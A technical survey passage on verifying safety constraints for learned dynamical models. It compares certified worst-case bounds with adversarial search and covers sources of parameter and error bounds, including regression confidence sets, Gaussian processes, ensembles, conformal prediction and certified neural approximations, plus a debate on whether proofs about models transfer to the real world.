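# Verifying safety constraints for learned dynamical models with analytic bounds and adversarial search

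## Learned models, safety constraints and the quantity to be bounded

A learned dynamical model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that takes the current state of a system and a control input and returns the next state. Engineers build these models for drones, cars and other machines whose physics they cannot derive accurately enough from first principles. A safety constraint forbids some states, such as positions inside an obstacle or speeds above a limit. Verifying the constraint means working out whether the model, run forward from a permitted starting state, can reach a forbidden one, and by how much it can violate the constraint. Nobody knows the starting state, the outside disturbances or the model's parameters exactly, so the answer has to cover every combination that remains possible.

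Analytic methods compute a proven upper bound on the overshoot. Adversarial search runs a numerical optimiser over the uncertain quantities and looks for the combination that violates the constraint most. The largest overshoot it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, and much of the subject concerns the gap between the two bounds.

### The model and its uncertain inputs

A general form of the model comes from Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*:

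$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, \theta, w_k).$$

The state $x_k$ is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, at step $k$. The control input is $u_k$, the parameters are $\theta$, and $w_k$ is an external disturbance. Lew and Pavone mention a quadrotor that carries a payload of uncertain mass through severe wind. The mass belongs in $\theta$ because it stays constant during the flight, and the wind belongs in $w_k$ because it can change at every step. They assume only that the initial state, the parameters and each disturbance lie in known, closed and bounded sets $\mathcal{X}_0$, $\Theta$ and $\mathbb{W}$, and they assign no probabilities at this stage.

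The function $f$ may be a physical formula with a few unknown coefficients, a neural network, or a mixture. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that computes proven bounds for neural networks, starts with a small mixture in which the next state equals the current one plus 0.1 times the output of a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) trains five networks on resampled copies of the same data, so $\theta$ is in effect a choice among five candidate models. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so the unknown $\theta$ is the function itself.

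A controller closes the loop. If it chooses $u_k = \pi(x_k)$, the input drops out as a separate quantity and leaves

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), \theta, w_k).$$

Verifying a learned controller means verifying this combined map. The controller $\pi$ is often a neural network too, in which case a bound has to pass through two networks at every step. A plan fixed in advance is simpler to verify because its inputs are known constants.

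The parameter set $\Theta$ contains the parameters consistent with the data, given some assumption about measurement noise. Replacing it with a single best estimate can cause unsafe states to be classified as safe. Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, tested this on a two-state system with six unknown coefficients and one recorded trajectory of 20 noisy samples. They computed the starting states from which some choice of control keeps the system out of a disc for six seconds. The computed set lay inside the true safe set when they allowed for the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients, but included unsafe states when they treated the estimated coefficients as exact.

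### The violation of a trajectory

Write the constraint as $g(x) \le 0$. For a speed limit, $g$ is the speed minus the limit. The violation of a trajectory over $N$ steps is its worst value of $g$:

$$v = \max_{0 \le k \le N} g(x_k).$$

If $v$ is positive, the trajectory entered the forbidden region, and $v$ measures how deep it went. If $v$ is zero or negative, the trajectory is safe, and $|v|$ is the margin at the closest approach. Taking the maximum over time prevents a long stretch of safe driving from offsetting one collision. Liu, Cho and Choi use the opposite sign, with a constraint function that is negative inside the unsafe set, and score a trajectory by its smallest value.

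Some requirements are more complex than always staying inside the permitted region, such as reaching a charging point within a minute of a low-battery warning. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing these requirements down. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes its robustness function, a signed number for how far a trajectory satisfies or breaks a requirement. For the requirement to stay inside the permitted region, robustness is $-v$.

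### Three targets

The violation depends on the initial state, the parameters and the whole sequence of disturbances. Its largest value over everything allowed is the worst-case violation,

$$V^* = \max_{x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\; \theta \in \Theta,\; w_k \in \mathbb{W}} v(x_0, \theta, w_0, \ldots, w_{N-1}).$$

If $f$, $\pi$ and $g$ are continuous and the sets are closed and bounded, some allowed combination reaches this maximum, so the model can produce a trajectory that attains $V^*$.

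Given probability distributions over the uncertain quantities, one can instead bound the mean violation $\mathbb{E}[v]$ or the probability of violation $P(v > 0)$. An upper bound on either is an expected-case bound, but neither quantity should be used in place of the other. If 60% of runs finish with a margin of 0.5 and the other 40% overshoot by 0.1, the mean violation is −0.26, well below zero, even though the probability of violation is 0.4.

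Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, commonly uses yet another average, the expected total of a safety cost over the run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting this total is not equivalent to limiting the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. Their training method accepts either kind of requirement. If each unsafe step costs one unit, any run that violates the constraint costs at least one unit. The expected cost is therefore at least as large as the probability of violation, so a cap on the cost also caps the probability, though the cap may be very loose. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps in the forbidden region and the others stay out of it, the probability of violation is 1% and the expected cost is 0.5.

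A probability of safety also needs a time span. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) stresses that guaranteeing each step is safe with high probability does not make the whole operation safe with high probability. If each step is safe with 99% probability and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps stays safe only about 37% of the time. The event $v > 0$ avoids this problem because it refers to the entire trajectory.

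The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks constraints as hard, probabilistic or soft, where soft means that a penalty only discourages violations. A probabilistic constraint becomes a hard one when its required probability is 1, so the probability target approaches the worst case as that probability rises to 1. But the worst case is not useful when the noise is unbounded. A Gaussian disturbance can take any value, so for most systems $V^*$ is infinite, however unlikely the bad outcomes are.

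### Search from below, certificates from above

One inequality organises the worst-case problem:

$$v_{\text{found}} \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; \bar{V}.$$

The left-hand term, $v_{\text{found}}$, is the largest violation that any simulation has produced. Each simulation runs the model with an allowed initial state, $\theta$ and disturbance sequence, so the resulting $v$ cannot exceed the maximum over all such choices. Adversarial search uses an optimiser to make these choices and increase $v_{\text{found}}$, but the optimiser may stop before reaching that maximum. Li and colleagues note that gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill, is fast but typically reaches only a local optimum.

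The right-hand side is the certified bound $\bar{V}$, a number proved to be at least as large as $V^*$. A common method computes it from the reachable set, which contains all states the system can occupy at a given step. Computing that set exactly is rarely practical, so the method encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box, and takes the largest value of $g$ over the enclosure. Points in the enclosure that the system can never reach may inflate the bound.

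If $\bar{V}$ is zero or negative, so is $V^*$, and the model is safe for every allowed initial state, parameter and disturbance. This guarantee applies to the real machine only if some $\theta$ in $\Theta$ describes the machine and its disturbances stay within $\mathbb{W}$. If $v_{\text{found}}$ is positive, the model is unsafe, and the search has produced a trajectory that an engineer can replay. That trajectory may use a parameter value that is possible but not the true one, and more data could then rule that value out.

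In the remaining case, $v_{\text{found}} \le 0 < \bar{V}$, the two bounds do not determine whether the system is safe. It may be safe with a loose certificate, or unsafe with a search that missed the violation. Most of the methods for neural networks were developed for image classification, where an attack is a search for a small change to the input that alters the predicted label. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) likewise notes that a failed attack does not show that the network is safe. The sign convention in that literature is often reversed, with a safety margin minimised where control engineers would maximise a violation. Attacks then give an upper bound on the minimum margin, and certificates give a lower bound.

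A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, which holds whenever its reported bound satisfies $\bar{V} \ge V^*$. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance as safe or unsafe. A sound method can be incomplete. For example, a method that always returns $\bar{V} = \infty$ is sound but can never show that a system is safe. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks' decisions, describes a more realistic case, in which loose bounds leave the verifier in a "don't know" state although the property holds.

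Published definitions of "sound" differ on whether a sound method may report a false violation, which matters when comparing tools. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". They allow a sound but incomplete method to return "violated" because its enclosure extends into the forbidden region, even if no trajectory goes there. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reserves "sound" for methods whose proofs and counterexamples are both genuine. In the terms used here, $\bar{V} > 0$ alone is never evidence of a violation.

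Conservatism is the difference $\bar{V} - V^*$, and a bound is tight when this difference is small. Since $V^*$ is usually unknown, nobody can measure conservatism directly. What researchers can measure is the gap

$$\bar{V} - v_{\text{found}} = (\bar{V} - V^*) + (V^* - v_{\text{found}}),$$

which adds the conservatism of the certificate to the shortfall of the search. A small gap therefore shows that both are good. A large gap does not identify the culprit. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) plots the two bounds against the size of the permitted input change, and the distance between the curves serves as its measure of tightness.

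The closer $V^*$ is to zero, the tighter the bound must be. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) argues that a certificate has to be tight only while the attack has not yet succeeded, because a successful attack already proves a violation. A crude bound is enough when the true margin is 0.5, but almost any approximation will be inconclusive when it is 0.01.

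### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

The definition of $V^*$ uses the same $\theta$ at every step. Many methods drop this condition because it is much easier to compute the set of possible states one step at a time. Lew and Pavone show the effect with $x_{k+1} = \theta x_k$, $\theta \in \{1, 2\}$ and $x_0 = 1$. If $\theta = 1$ the state stays at 1, and if $\theta = 2$ it goes to 2 and then 4, so the reachable set after two steps is $\{1, 4\}$. Step-by-step propagation first computes $\{1, 2\}$, discards the link between each state and the $\theta$ that produced it, and applies both values of $\theta$ to both states. It returns $\{1, 2, 4\}$, but the state can reach 2 after two steps only if $\theta$ equals 1 at one step and 2 at the other.

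Here the largest state is still 4, so the difference does not affect whether an upper limit on $x$ holds. In other systems it can. One example is $x_{k+1} = \theta - x_k$ with $\theta$ in $[0, 1]$ and $x_0 = 0$. For a fixed $\theta$, the state alternates between 0 and $\theta$, so it never leaves $[0, 1]$. If $\theta$ may change at every step, the state can be anywhere from −5 to 5 after ten steps, and the range keeps widening.

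This error leaves a worst-case bound sound but makes it looser. The sequences in which $\theta$ may change include those in which it stays constant, so allowing changes can raise the maximum but not lower it. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) attributes the conservatism of most robust predictive controllers to this error, and avoids much of it by sampling whole functions from the Gaussian process and keeping each one fixed along its trajectory.

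Letting an uncertain parameter vary independently at every step only loosens a worst-case bound, but it can make a probabilistic bound unsound. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated 20,000 trajectories of systems such as $x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + \theta + w_k$, once with a random $\theta$ that stays constant and once with a fresh draw at every step. Fresh draws gave a much narrower spread of trajectories, because independent errors partly cancel while a constant error accumulates. If $\theta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in this system, its long-run contribution to the standard deviation of the state is $\sigma/(1 - 0.95) = 20\sigma$ when it is constant, and $\sigma/\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 3.2\sigma$ when it is redrawn at every step. A probability of violation computed from the narrower spread can therefore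 be far too low.

Chua and colleagues built both options into their planner. One variant picks a new network from the ensemble at every step of a simulated trajectory, and the other keeps the same network throughout, on the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), sampling from the distribution of whole trajectories removes the independence assumption but runs into the curse of dimensionality over long horizons. When a quantity does drift, as when a battery weakens during flight, the changing parameter is the right model.

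### A running example

A system with one state is small enough to solve exactly, and gives a known answer against which to hold each method:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k, \qquad x_0 = 1, \qquad a \in [0.85, 0.95] \text{ fixed}, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1,$$

with the constraint $|x_k| \le 1.5$, or $g(x) = |x| - 1.5$. The parameter set is the interval for $a$. There is no separate control input; one can read the equation as a closed loop with the controller already inside it.

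Whatever the values of $a$ and $w_k$, the size of the state obeys $|x_{k+1}| \le 0.95\,|x_k| + 0.1$. Let $b_k$ be the sequence that starts at $b_0 = 1$ and satisfies this with equality. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives $b_{k+1} - 2 = 0.95\,(b_k - 2)$, and therefore

$$|x_k| \le b_k = 2 - 0.95^k.$$

Setting $a = 0.95$ and $w_k = 0.1$ at every step reaches this limit, so it is the exact worst case. Since $b_k$ grows with $k$, the worst case over $N$ steps occurs at the last step, and $V^* = 0.5 - 0.95^N$.

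| Steps $N$ | Largest possible $\lvert x_N \rvert$ | Worst-case violation $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | −0.4500 |
| 5 | 1.2262 | −0.2738 |
| 10 | 1.4013 | −0.0987 |
| 13 | 1.4867 | −0.0133 |
| 14 | 1.5123 | +0.0123 |
| 20 | 1.6415 | +0.1415 |
| No limit | approaches 2 | approaches +0.5 |

The system is safe for 13 steps and can violate the constraint at step 14. Both horizons are demanding tests. A certified bound proves safety over 13 steps only if it exceeds the true worst case by at most 0.0133. To find the violation at step 14, a search must come within 0.0123 of the optimum, which requires $a$ above about 0.949 even when every disturbance is at its upper limit.

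If $a$ is taken to be exactly the midpoint, $0.9$, the largest possible state is $0.9^k + (1 - 0.9^k) = 1$ at every step, and the system appears safe forever. The bound on $|x_{k+1}|$ stays the same if $a$ changes from step to step, because its derivation does not assume that $a$ is constant.

The probability of violation is a separate quantity. If $a = 0.95$ and the disturbances are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, a 14-step run breaks the constraint with probability about $10^{-26}$, since all fourteen disturbances must be very close to +0.1.

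## Where the parameter set and the error bound come from

A certified bound starts from something that the proof itself does not establish. Either the verifier takes a parameter set $\Theta$ as given, or it takes a limit on how far the model's prediction can lie from the real next state. Write $f$ for the true one-step map and $\hat f$ for the fitted model. A one-step error bound is a function $\varepsilon$ with

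$$\|f(x,u) - \hat f(x,u)\| \le \varepsilon(x,u)$$

for every allowed state and input. The real system then behaves like $\hat f$ plus a disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the verifier can handle that disturbance like any other. If the set or the error bound is wrong, a flawless proof can certify a machine that crashes.

The simplest source of a parameter set is a hard limit on the noise. In the running example, a recorded step from $x$ to $x'$ is possible only if $|x' - a x| \le 0.1$. Suppose one recorded step went from 1 to 0.95 and another from 1 to 0.85. The first allows any $a$ between 0.85 and 1.05, and the second allows any $a$ between 0.75 and 0.95, so only values in $[0.85, 0.95]$ are consistent with both. If the noise limit holds, this set is certain to contain the true $a$.

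That limit matters because an engineer who believes the noise never exceeds 0.05 would conclude from the same two steps that $a$ is exactly 0.9. The truth could be $a = 0.95$ with disturbances of 0 and −0.1, and the engineer could not detect the mistake from the two measurements.

A parameter set also gives an error bound. With $\hat f(x) = 0.9x$ and $a$ in $[0.85, 0.95]$, the error is at most $0.05|x|$. Replacing this with its largest value in the permitted region, 0.075, gives a simpler but looser bound. The constant bound proves safety for only 10 steps, while the state-dependent bound proves it for all 13.

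### Confidence sets from linear regression

Gaussian noise has no hard limit, but for linear systems, regression can still give a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to build a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's input as little as possible while keeping the next state safe. The system is $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$.

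Let $z_t$ be the list of states and inputs at step $t$, and let $\theta$ be one row of the combined matrix $[A\;B]$. Least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large parameters gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. A standard result, of which Farokhi and colleagues use a version, places the true $\theta$ in an ellipsoid around the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top V (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \beta^2, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_t z_t z_t^\top,$$

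$$\beta = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}}\right)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,s.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the noise, and $s$ is an upper limit on the size of $\theta$. The engineer has to know both limits beforehand. At a new point $z$, the ellipsoid limits the prediction error of that row to $\beta\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$.

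The set shrinks as $V$ grows, and $V$ grows only in directions that the data cover. If the control input never changes independently of the state, the regression cannot separate their effects, and the ellipsoid stays long in the directions that the data miss. Control engineers therefore require persistence of excitation, meaning that the data keep varying in every direction. Then the smallest eigenvalue of $V$ grows in proportion to the number of measurements $k$, while $\beta$ grows only like $\sqrt{\ln k}$, so the width of the set falls roughly as $\sqrt{(\ln k)/k}$.

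In the running example, $V$ is a single number, $\lambda + \sum_t x_t^2$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, $\lambda = 0.01$, $s = 1$ and 95% confidence, the set narrows to $\hat a \pm 0.05$ when $V$ reaches about 96, which takes about 96 measurements at states of size 1. With no input and $a = 0.9$, the state fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23. Each measurement then adds only about 0.05 to $V$, so the same precision takes about 1,800 measurements.

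Farokhi and colleagues use the ellipsoid to compute a margin, and the filter tightens every constraint by that margin. The part of the margin that covers model error tends to zero under persistent excitation, but the part that covers noise remains. The noise part is also loose. For one state and a 1% allowed probability of violation, it is 14 standard deviations under their initial formula, whereas Gaussian noise needs fewer than three. They later reduce it by estimating the noise covariance from data as well. Their guarantee applies only to the next step, so the probability of violation still accumulates over a run.

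### Gaussian processes with a known function norm

For nonlinear dynamics the ellipsoid has a counterpart in function space. A Gaussian process predicts a mean $\mu_i(z)$ and a standard deviation $\rho_i(z)$ for each component $i$ of the next state. Its kernel $k(z,z')$ determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, state the usual conditions under which these predictions yield a valid error bound. The main one is that each component of the true dynamics has a norm of at most $B_i$ in the function space that belongs to the kernel, with $B_i$ known. For a function $f = \sum_j \alpha_j k(z_j, \cdot)$ the squared norm is $\sum_{j,l}\alpha_j\alpha_l k(z_j,z_l)$, and it becomes large when the function varies faster than the kernel suggests. The bound is

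$$|f_i(z) - \mu_i(z)| \le \left(B_i + \sqrt{\ln\det(I + \sigma^{-2}K_i) + 2\ln(n_x/\delta)}\right)\rho_i(z),$$

where $K_i$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, $n_x$ is the number of states and $\sigma$ describes the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it holds for all components, all inputs and all updates of the model at once. A single $\delta$ therefore covers an entire run, which makes this guarantee stronger than the per-step one of the safety filter.

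The weak point is $B_i$, which no finite data set can determine because the true function could pass through every measurement and have a sharp spike in between. If $B_i$ is too small, the set may exclude the true dynamics, while a larger value loosens every later bound. Far from the data, the error bound adds nothing to the assumed norm limit, which already confines $f_i(z)$ to $\pm B_i$ when $k(z,z) \le 1$. The formula gives an interval at least that wide wherever $\rho_i(z)$ is close to 1.

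### Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution over parameters and updates it with the data. A credible set contains a share $1-\delta$ of the resulting posterior distribution. In the running example, a Gaussian prior for $a$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives the same estimate as the regression above, but its 95% credible interval narrows to $\pm 0.05$ when $V$ is about 15, compared with 96 for the confidence set. The credible interval has a weaker guarantee. It contains the true $a$ 95% of the time if the prior correctly describes how values of $a$ arise, whereas the confidence set's guarantee holds for any fixed $a$ of size up to 1, however long the engineer keeps collecting data.

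Neural networks make this harder, since a prior over millions of weights is difficult to check against physical knowledge and the posterior has no formula. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on proving AI systems safe, notes that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable. It favours approximations that converge to the true posterior as computation increases, such as networks trained to sample from it. With finite computation, a credible set obtained this way may omit parameters that the data allow, so the worst case over that set can be too low even if the verifier maximises over it exactly.

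An ensemble of networks takes less computation, and engineers use the disagreement among its members to estimate the error. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) train five networks and assume that the true dynamics lie within three standard deviations of their mean, a measure they call heuristic. Any five numbers lie within three standard deviations of their mean, so this interval covers every network in the ensemble, but the true dynamics may lie outside it. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement underestimates the error.

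Wang and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the real error stays within the interval. In a simulation, they computed the starting states from which a controller can keep a pendulum within $0.6\pi$ radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed set lay inside the true safe set when they used the disagreement, but extended beyond it when they used only the mean prediction. They also drove a small wheeled robot with a payload in a rectangular area. The robot left the area from two starting points under the controller based on the mean prediction, and stayed inside from two nearby points under the robust controller. Four runs provide little evidence about rare errors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may not match the errors that occur.

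### Conformal prediction and feedback

Conformal prediction makes an assumption about the data instead of the model. It sets aside $n$ measurements not used in training, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error bound $q$ is the error at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, which is the 4,751st smallest for 5,000 measurements and $\delta = 0.05$. If a new measurement and the 5,000 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks. It is therefore at most $q$ with probability at least 95%, however inaccurate the network is and whatever the distribution of the noise.

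This guarantee is an average over states. The model's error could exceed $q$ by any amount at every state in a region that makes up 5% of the data, and the 95% coverage would still hold. So $q$ cannot serve as $\varepsilon$ in a worst-case proof without a further assumption. A single constant can also be too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues tried conformal intervals on their pendulum, with 5,000 calibration samples and 95% coverage. With 300 training samples, the computed safe set was empty because errors in the hardest states widened the interval everywhere.

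Feedback tends to break exchangeability because each state in a trajectory depends on the one before it, so the order of the measurements carries information. Calibrating the model under one controller and then deploying another causes a bigger problem, because the new controller visits different states. Suppose the model is $0.9x$, the true dynamics are $0.95x$, and the calibration controller keeps $|x|$ below 0.5. Leaving noise aside, the calibration errors never exceed 0.025. If a new controller lets the state reach 1.5, the error there is 0.075. A controller that plans with the model can make the shift worse, since it steers toward states where the model predicts good results, including some where the prediction is wrong.

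Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, give this violation as a reason to prefer hard bounds. They note that adaptive versions of conformal prediction do not require exchangeability but guarantee coverage only as a long-run average. An adaptive bound could meet a 95% target over a hundred steps even if it failed on five consecutive steps beside an obstacle. Engineers can restore exchangeability by calibrating on whole trajectories recorded independently under the final controller, but they must record and calibrate again whenever the controller changes.

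### Known equations and a cheaper substitute

These statistical assumptions are unnecessary when the true equations are available and the network only approximates them. Engineers use such approximations because a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, is linear on each of many small regions, and linear dynamics are easier to verify. Since both $f$ and $\hat f$ are known, a program can prove a bound on the error $\|f(x) - \hat f(x)\|$ over a whole domain.

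Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, bounded a network's error using a loop of two programs. A learner trains the network on sampled states. A certifier then uses dReal, a solver for logical formulas over nonlinear arithmetic, to look for a state where the error exceeds a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. If the certifier finds one, the learner adds it and nearby points to the samples and trains again. If the certifier proves that none exists, every trajectory of the true system within the domain is also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance of size at most $\varepsilon$. A proof that the disturbed network is safe then also applies to the true system.

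In the safety tests, the conventional tool Flow* took 1.3 seconds on a jet engine model, while the networks took 215. Flow* failed on three models with square or cube roots and on a fourth with nested exponentials, all of which the networks handled in 19 to 308 seconds. Certification took up most of the time for the networks, which had at most 28 hidden units.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, remove the nonlinear solver. Their method divides the domain into boxes, and in a box with centre $c$ it replaces the true dynamics by a first-order model plus a remainder:

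$$f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x - c) + r, \qquad r \in [R^{\min}, R^{\max}],$$

where $J(c)$ is the matrix of first derivatives at the centre. Taylor's theorem limits each component of the remainder to $\tfrac12 M\|x-c\|^2$, with $M$ a bound on the second derivatives in the box. For functions that curve in one direction only, the method computes tighter limits from the ends of the interval.

Everything except the network is now linear in $x$. A network verifier, Marabou, can therefore check whether any point of the box satisfies

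$$f(c) + J(c)(x-c) + R^{\max} - \hat f(x) \ge \varepsilon$$

or the mirror-image condition with $R^{\min}$. If no point does, for any output, the box is certified. If Marabou returns a point, the method evaluates the true equations there. An error above $\varepsilon$ makes it a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the remainder caused a false alarm, and the method halves the box along one axis and tries again. It also halves a box without calling Marabou whenever the remainder interval is wider than $\varepsilon$.

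Halving a box's width in a curved direction cuts that direction's contribution to the remainder by about three quarters, so small boxes are needed only where the equations curve sharply. One benchmark models the water level in a tank as $\dot x = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$ for levels from 0.1 to 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, a box can extend only about 0.05 to either side of its centre when the tank is almost empty, but more than 1 when it is nearly full. The method checks each output separately and distributes boxes over several processors.

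Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on a desktop computer, with a one-hour time limit. The larger networks have three layers of 64 units.

| System | Input dimensions | Small network: new method / dReal | Larger network: new method / dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.02 s / 0.02 s | 0.56 s / 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 4.35 s / 27.2 s | 19.3 s / over 1 h |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.23 s / 9.99 s | 3.92 s / over 1 h |
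| Steam governor | 3 | 0.18 s / 39.4 s | 69.5 s / over 1 h |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not tested | 94.5 s / over 1 h |

The larger networks also had to meet tighter error limits, such as 0.012 instead of 0.039 for the jet engine. How tight the limit must be depends on the horizon. In the running example, a substitute model would have to be accurate to about 0.0014 per step for the 13-step proof to hold.

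Another test shows that a model with a low average error can still have large errors at some points. A network predicted 50 future states of a two-dimensional system from its initial state, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method certified 99.03% of the domain in 163 seconds and found 29 violations. These came from two initial states, both near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. Engineers can keep the system out of the uncertified region and rely on the model elsewhere.

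The largest experiment is closer to the usual situation with learned models. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network of 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then certified a network of 67,000 parameters against the larger one. ReLU networks have no second derivatives to bound, so they replaced the Taylor models with CROWN, which encloses a network between linear functions. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ on a domain 60 units wide, the run took 89 hours and checked 3.5 million boxes. The certificate bounds the distance between the two networks, but not the large network's error relative to the Lorenz equations.

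### Whether a proof about a model carries over to the world

For a physical machine, some of that distance always remains, and researchers disagree about how much a proof is worth despite it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to base the safety of advanced AI on three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They want the world model to overestimate the possible effects wherever feasible, and $\Theta$ and $\mathbb{W}$ serve that purpose here.

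"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, just above having no model. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 of models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. A neural network fitted to flight data would be at Level 1, no matter how tight the bounds a verifier computes for it.

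Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification fails because of the gap between model and world. Formal proofs need a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have for real situations. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could obtain models and initial data accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. On this view, a better verifier would not help because the error is in its input.

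Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. The formula is correct if the limit $p$ holds at every step regardless of what happened before, but the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a $p$ of about one in 100,000. Justifying $p$ also requires the methods above, with their assumptions about noise, function norms, priors or exchangeability.

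The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That does not follow for the models a verifier needs, because a proof has to cover every case, while a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct its errors as it goes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing a set of behaviours for each person instead, which keeps the proof sound but makes it more conservative.

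Their last reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. This is their best argument, since testing also depends on assumptions, such as that deployment conditions will resemble test conditions. It supports using proofs as one method among several, but doesn't show that they give high assurance in open environments. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position. He likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still "challenging to construct".

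The objection is much weaker for a spacecraft or a pendulum than for an AI system that deals with people and markets, because engineers know the equations of the machine and can restrict where it operates. They can also check the error bound while the machine runs, since every step gives a measurement of the prediction error. One measured error larger than $\varepsilon$ plus the noise limit refutes the bound, and a backup controller can then take over. The check won't protect the machine if the first large error occurs too close to an obstacle for the backup controller to avoid it.

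## Closed-form worst-case bounds from error growth

A safety constraint has to hold over many steps, so bounding a model's error after one step is not enough. When the model runs forward on its own predictions, each error becomes part of the input to the next step. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) bounds the accumulated error using only the one-step error and a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs.

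Let $x_k$ be the true state, $\hat x_k$ the predicted one and $e_k$ the distance between them. Let $\varepsilon$ cover both the model error and the disturbance in one step, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model $\hat f$. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(x_k)$ gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \|x_{k+1} - \hat f(x_k)\| + \|\hat f(x_k) - \hat f(\hat x_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L\,e_k.$$

If both trajectories start from the same state, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1+L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$ after three. Summing the series gives

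$$e_K \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^K - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $K\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. If the starting state is known only to within a distance $r$, the bound increases by $L^K r$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the result depends far more on $L$ than on anything else:

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | Error bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
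| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

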